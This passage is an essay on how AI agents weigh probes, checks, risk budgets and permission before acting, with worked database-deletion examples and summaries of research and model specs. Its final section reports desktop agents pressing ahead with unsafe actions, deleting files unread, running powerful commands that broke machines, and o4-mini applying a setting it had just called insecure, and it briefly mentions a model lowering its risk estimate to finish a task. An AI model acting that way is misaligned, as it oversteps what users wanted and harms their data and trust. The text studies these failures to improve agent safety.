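| 8% to 80% | Ask the owner |
| Above 80% | Leave the table alone |

The scream test does best at the top of the table because it causes no disruption unless somebody is using the data. At the bottom, the test will probably show that the data is in use, so even a reliable answer isn't worth the owner's time.

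The best choice also depends on how much a wrong deletion would lose. If the loss were only 100, reading the logs would be worth 3.8, which is better than asking. If it were 1,000, reading the logs alone would be useless, because even after a clean log the remaining risk of a wrong deletion would outweigh the gain from deleting.

The owner may also be wrong. If the owner has a 1% chance of forgetting that the table is in use, asking is worth only 3.3, the same as reading the logs.

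So far R and K have been zero. Suppose the company suspects the owner of fraud, the table contains evidence, and asking creates a 2% chance that the owner destroys other evidence worth 100. Then R is 2 and asking is worth only 1.5. Or suppose the logs contain patients' searches, and copying them into the agent's own records causes an expected harm of 0.5. Then K is 0.5 and reading the logs is worth 2.8.

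The agent can do better than any single probe by combining two. If it reads the logs first and finds no use, the chance that the table is in use falls from 10% to about 0.55%. It can then disable the table as a final check. Counted from the start, this adds only 0.1 × 0.05 × 30 = 0.15 in expected harm, so the whole plan is worth

4.5 − 0.2 − 0.15 = 4.15

The scream test was the worst of the three probes to run first, but it is the best one to run second because checking the logs has removed most of its risk. It only works if anyone the logs missed will complain. A tax program that reads the table once a year might not show up in a month of logs or during a week's outage, in which case the scream test adds nothing.

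### Scoring a probe by what it clears

An agent rarely has such exact numbers. Akewar and Ranjan's program needs fewer of them, because it classifies each action as simply safe or unsafe in each plausible state of the world. To choose among probes that could rule out the states blocking an action, it scores each one by

expected reduction in the weight of the blocking states / cost of the probe

In the database case, the only state that blocks the deletion is the one where the table is in use. Its weight is its probability, 0.1. Asking the owner removes this state 90% of the time, so the expected reduction is 0.09 and the score is 0.09/1 = 0.09. The scream test gives the same expected reduction, but if its cost includes the expected harm of 3, its score is only 0.09/3 = 0.03.

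The score for reading the logs depends on whether a clean log is strong enough evidence to rule out the blocking state. If so, reading them scores about 0.45, five times as much as asking. If not, it scores 0, because the agent still couldn't delete the table.

The score therefore differs from the net value in two ways. It divides by the cost instead of subtracting it, which favors low-cost probes, so it can rank the logs above asking even though asking has a slightly higher net value. It also leaves out how bad an unsafe action would be, so it would be the same whether a wrong deletion lost 200 or 20,000. The test for ruling out a state therefore has to be stricter when an unsafe action would do more harm. Akewar and Ranjan warn against applying a cutoff set for reversible file edits to financial transactions or access to secrets.

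Some probes, such as looking up a file's owner or checking a permission, observe the current state. Others, such as a dry run or a list of the changes a command would make, show what effect an action would have. The two kinds provide different information. For example, a dry run of a deletion might show that it would remove 40,000 rows, but it wouldn't show who needs them.

Under Akewar and Ranjan's rules, an agent may stage a reversible change and inspect the result before making it final, but an irreversible action has to pass the safety test first. Some probes are hard to classify. Disabling a table is reversible, but an order that a customer couldn't place during the outage may be lost permanently. They list clarifying questions among the low-risk probes and sending a message among the irreversible actions, so a question sent to the owner fits both categories.

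In the simulation, the first probe provided most of the benefit, by itself raising the share of tasks completed safely to 95.1%. Allowing up to four probes was no better than allowing two. A simpler agent that checked one plausible state at random and then acted on its best guess took unsafe actions 4.8% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the full program. The gap was widest when the agent's records contradicted each other (8.2% versus 1.2%), apparently because a random check was often unrelated to the contradiction that mattered.

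When Akewar and Ranjan left the true state off the program's list of states about 10% of the time, its rate of unsafe actions rose to 10.1%. Probes couldn't fix this, because they could only distinguish among the states on the list.

When no probe scores well enough, the program waits if the agent lacks evidence and asks for approval if the agent lacks authority. An agent that doesn't know whether the table is in use needs information, but one that knows the table is unused and isn't allowed to delete it needs approval, which it can't get by reading logs.

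### Robots that can be destroyed while looking

A robot that explores a mine or a damaged nuclear plant may be destroyed by the hazard it is trying to map. Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *When Information is Worth the Risk*, score each path such a robot could take by

information − η · w(risk)

The information is how much the path should reduce uncertainty about the map. The risk is the chance that a hazard destroys the robot on the way, and η sets how much information the robot would give up to avoid that risk. The function w can exaggerate small risks, as people often do. At one setting, the robot treats a 1% risk as about 12%.

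Suppose one path offers 6 units of information with a 40% risk, and another offers 5 units with a 10% risk. If w leaves risks unchanged, the robot should switch to the safer path when η exceeds (6 − 5)/(0.4 − 0.1) ≈ 3.3.

Srivastava and colleagues tested several rules on simulated 15 × 15 grids, sending out a robot 40 times per run. The table gives averages from their main experiment, with information measured in nats, a standard unit of uncertainty.

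| Rule for choosing a path | Information gained | Robots lost to hazards | Robots lost in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most information | 41.7 | 14.6 | 21.2 |
| Information minus twice the risk | 38.9 | 8.0 | 16.2 |
| The same, exaggerating small risks | 18.5 | 3.2 | 11.8 |
| Most information with a risk of at most 35% | 8.2 | 1.3 | 10.0 |

Subtracting the risk cut losses to hazards by 45% and the information gathered by only 7%. A destroyed robot makes no further observations, so a dangerous path often yields less information than expected. In one example, a robot that looked only for information made one of its eight planned observations before it failed, while a more careful robot made all eight.

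For an AI agent, this means that a hazard can lower V as well as raise S. A query that crashes the server holding the logs does damage and also prevents the agent from reading them. Probing that gets the agent's access revoked has a similar effect.

The fixed limit of 35% did badly, probably because risk adds up along a path. Suppose the robot thinks each unexplored square has a 10% chance of containing a hazard, which would destroy it 70% of the time. Six such squares carry a risk of 1 − 0.93^6 ≈ 35.3%, so the robot can never plan a path through more than five. Robots under this limit still broke down for mechanical reasons, and they gained only about 0.8 nats per robot lost, compared with 2.4 for robots that subtracted the risk instead. A higher limit might have done better, but someone would have to know in advance how high to set it.

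Exaggerating small risks made the robots more cautious but wasn't clearly better than simply subtracting the risk. Srivastava and colleagues don't recommend a single setting for every mission. Their method also counts all information about the map equally, including information that would never affect a decision.

### When asking pays

Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, prove two rules for when an agent should ask a question or look something up. Active inference is a theory, influential in neuroscience, in which an agent chooses actions partly for the outcomes it prefers and partly for what it will learn. Under the simpler rule, the agent should ask if

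expected information > λ · cost

where λ converts the cost into units of information. The other rule is essentially the value-of-information test, under which the agent should ask if the answer is expected to reduce its losses by more than the weighted cost.

The two rules can give different results. In the database case, the owner's answer provides about 0.47 bits of information, however bad a wrong deletion would be. If a wrong deletion lost only 2, deleting the table now would be worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 2 = 4.3. The owner's answer would raise this to 4.5, a gain of only 0.2, so the agent shouldn't give up 1 to get it. The simpler rule doesn't account for how the answer's value depends on the loss from a wrong deletion. The two rules are equivalent if the agent's only job is to state accurate probabilities and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth.

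Dutta and colleagues tested this on an agent writing product descriptions for a user with hidden preferences about tone, length and format. Each question used more tokens than the last. A program checked the description's length and format but not its tone, so an answer about tone couldn't help the agent pass, even though it would have been as informative as one about format. The best policy gave most weight to format and least to tone, and asked at most two questions. On 24 new tasks, it passed the check 37.5% of the time using about 219 tokens per task, while an agent that asked nothing passed 4.2% of the time using about 112.

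Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also played a version of Twenty Questions in which a computer could work out the best strategy. The models narrowed down the possibilities steadily but asked more questions than necessary. Even asking the most informative question at each turn isn't always the best strategy over a whole game. Similarly, if the database agent plans only one step ahead, it will ask the owner and miss the better plan of reading the logs and then disabling the table.

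Neither rule has a separate term for harm from the answer itself. Dutta and colleagues point out that an agent good at asking questions could also be good at extracting sensitive details, and they recommend consent, audits and limits on follow-up questions.

An agent that treats information as a goal in itself can also stop exploring too soon. According to *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026), after an agent has tried an action N times, the error in its estimate of the action's value is roughly proportional to 1/√N, but the information it expects from another try is proportional to 1/N. After 100 tries, the error is still a tenth of what it was after the first, while the expected information has fallen to a hundredth. An agent that explores only when it expects to learn a lot may therefore abandon the best action while its estimate is still badly wrong.

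Taking the square root of the expected information fixes this, but the agent then does no better than one that just counts its tries. Information is a better guide when an agent's goals may change in response to what it finds, because the agent doesn't know in advance which facts it will need.

In another of their examples, an agent that is curious about its observations keeps choosing a worse action because the action always shows it something new. A database agent like this might keep reading the logs long after it had learned whether anyone was using the table.

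### Limits, budgets and permission

The main weakness of expected-value weighing is that it depends on the agent's estimates. If the agent puts the chance that the table is in use at 2% when it is really 10%, it will read the logs instead of asking the owner, and lose only 0.2 on average. But if it never considers that anyone might be using the table, it will see no value in any probe and will delete the table immediately, losing 15.5 on average. An agent that wants to finish its task may also lower its estimate of the danger without new evidence, as Mythos 5 did.

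A fixed limit is harder to argue with. Suppose an agent may never take an action with more than a 1% chance of causing harm. It then can't disable the table until checking the logs has lowered the chance to 0.55%. The limit leads to the best plan here, but it ignores the size of the harm. If a wrong deletion caused a loss of 20,000, the agent could still delete the table after finding a clean log, even though the expected loss would be about 110 and the gain at most 5. The limit would also forbid an action with a 2% chance of producing a harmless error message if someone counted that as harm.

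A risk limit on each action also lets the total risk grow with the number of actions. If the agent cleans up 100 tables using only the logs, its expected gain is 330, but it has a 39% chance of deleting at least one table that is in use. To keep that chance below 5%, it would have to lower the risk to about 0.05% per table, a tenth of the risk that remains after checking the logs. This would require a second check on most tables. Akewar and Ranjan suggest dividing a total risk budget among an agent's actions, but they didn't test the idea.

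A harm budget has problems of its own. An agent may use it up on unimportant tables and have nothing left for an important one. If a company runs 100 agents and gives each a budget of 10, it has accepted up to 1,000 in harm, perhaps without anyone deciding to. The calculation above also assumes independent errors, but if the logs leave out a whole department, the agent could delete all of that department's tables. And a budget can't account for harm that nobody notices or that the agent fails to report.

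Requiring permission brings in someone who may know more than the agent, but permission and information are different things. "Is anyone using this table?" asks the owner to find out. "May I delete this table?" can get a yes from someone who hasn't checked. Suppose that when a table is in use, the person approving the deletion says yes anyway with probability e. The request is then worth 3.5 − 20e, which is negative if e is above 17.5%. A person who has to approve hundreds of requests a day could easily do worse than that. (Handing the choice to a mentor avoids part of this problem.)

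I would require permission for actions that can't be undone and could do serious harm, and set a shared budget for small risks that many agents take repeatedly. Expected value is a good way to choose among the remaining probes. When an agent's models disagree about a probe, the agent can calculate the probe's expected value under each model and tolerate only small losses.

### What developers tell their models

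The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave. An earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) told models to consider which actions depend heavily on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. This is close to the idea behind the value of information. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents are expected to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their real-world side effects.

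OpenAI updated its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the new version tells models to check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and to seek clarification or offer safer alternatives where needed. In one example, a user asks for chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. Before ordering, the model should mention the allergy and ask whether to add a note, rather than ignore the allergy or tell the restaurant without asking.

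Models must also treat their side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. An agent following this rule wouldn't need to estimate how likely its surroundings are to be real before deciding to be careful. The exception could still cause trouble, because the person who says the side effects aren't real may be wrong. For example, Anthropic had told its models that they were offline when they weren't.

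Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that controlling and communicating side effects is now a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorization and on trade-offs between goals. Users can explicitly override principles at this level. thezvi regrets the change but mentions a view that it may make little practical difference. In the database case, a user could reasonably accept the risk to their own work, but the 30 in damage from an outage might fall on people who had never heard of the agent, and the user's permission doesn't reduce that harm.

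thezvi contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. An approach based on character presumably leaves more of the weighing to the model. This could help with hazards that no rule anticipated, but it also depends more on the model's estimates being honest.

A company's models may not follow the rules it writes for them. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect its updated guidelines, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

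### What agents do in practice

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. They wrote 90 tasks in which a sensible agent would stop, check or refuse at some point. On average, the agents showed an intention to pursue the goal anyway in 80.8% of tasks, and fully carried it out in 41.3%.

Danelski's *Blind Ambition* (2026), the University of California, Riverside's announcement of the study, mentions ten agents and models and reports that they caused damage 41% of the time. But the paper lists nine models, and its 41.3% figure refers to unwanted actions completed inside virtual machines, where they could not hurt real people.

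In one task, a user asked the agent to run a script that tidies up a folder, but the folder contained two scripts. Agents often guessed from the names and ran one without reading it, which deleted all the files. Opening both scripts would have taken a few seconds and had no side effects, so almost any way of weighing the options would have favored doing so. Across the 30 ambiguous tasks, agents showed the unwanted intention 74.0% of the time and fully acted on it 42.6% of the time.

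Other agents tried to create a 20,000 GB swap partition (disk space used as extra memory) on a disk that was far too small. When this failed in the ordinary settings window, they turned to more powerful commands, which sometimes left the virtual machine unable to start. Checking the disk's size would have shown that the task was impossible.

These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably provoked this behavior. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. An AI judge scored the results. It agreed with people on 93.75% of a sample of 48 runs, but all of those runs came from GPT-4.1. The two smallest models completed only about a fifth of the unwanted actions, mostly because they weren't capable enough.

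Asking the agents to pause and reflect before each step lowered their average rate of unwanted intentions from 80.8% to 61.4%. Claude Opus 4's rate fell from 63.3% to 21.1%, while one small model's rose slightly.

Some agents recognized the danger and went ahead anyway. A user asked OpenAI's o4-mini to protect confidential files with a setting that would let anyone on the computer read and change them. The agent noted that this was insecure, recommended a safer setting, and then applied the insecure one in the same step. In such a case, another probe won't help because the agent already has the information it needs. A separate program that blocks unsafe actions, like Akewar and Ranjan's, might help because it doesn't rely on the agent to act on its own conclusions.
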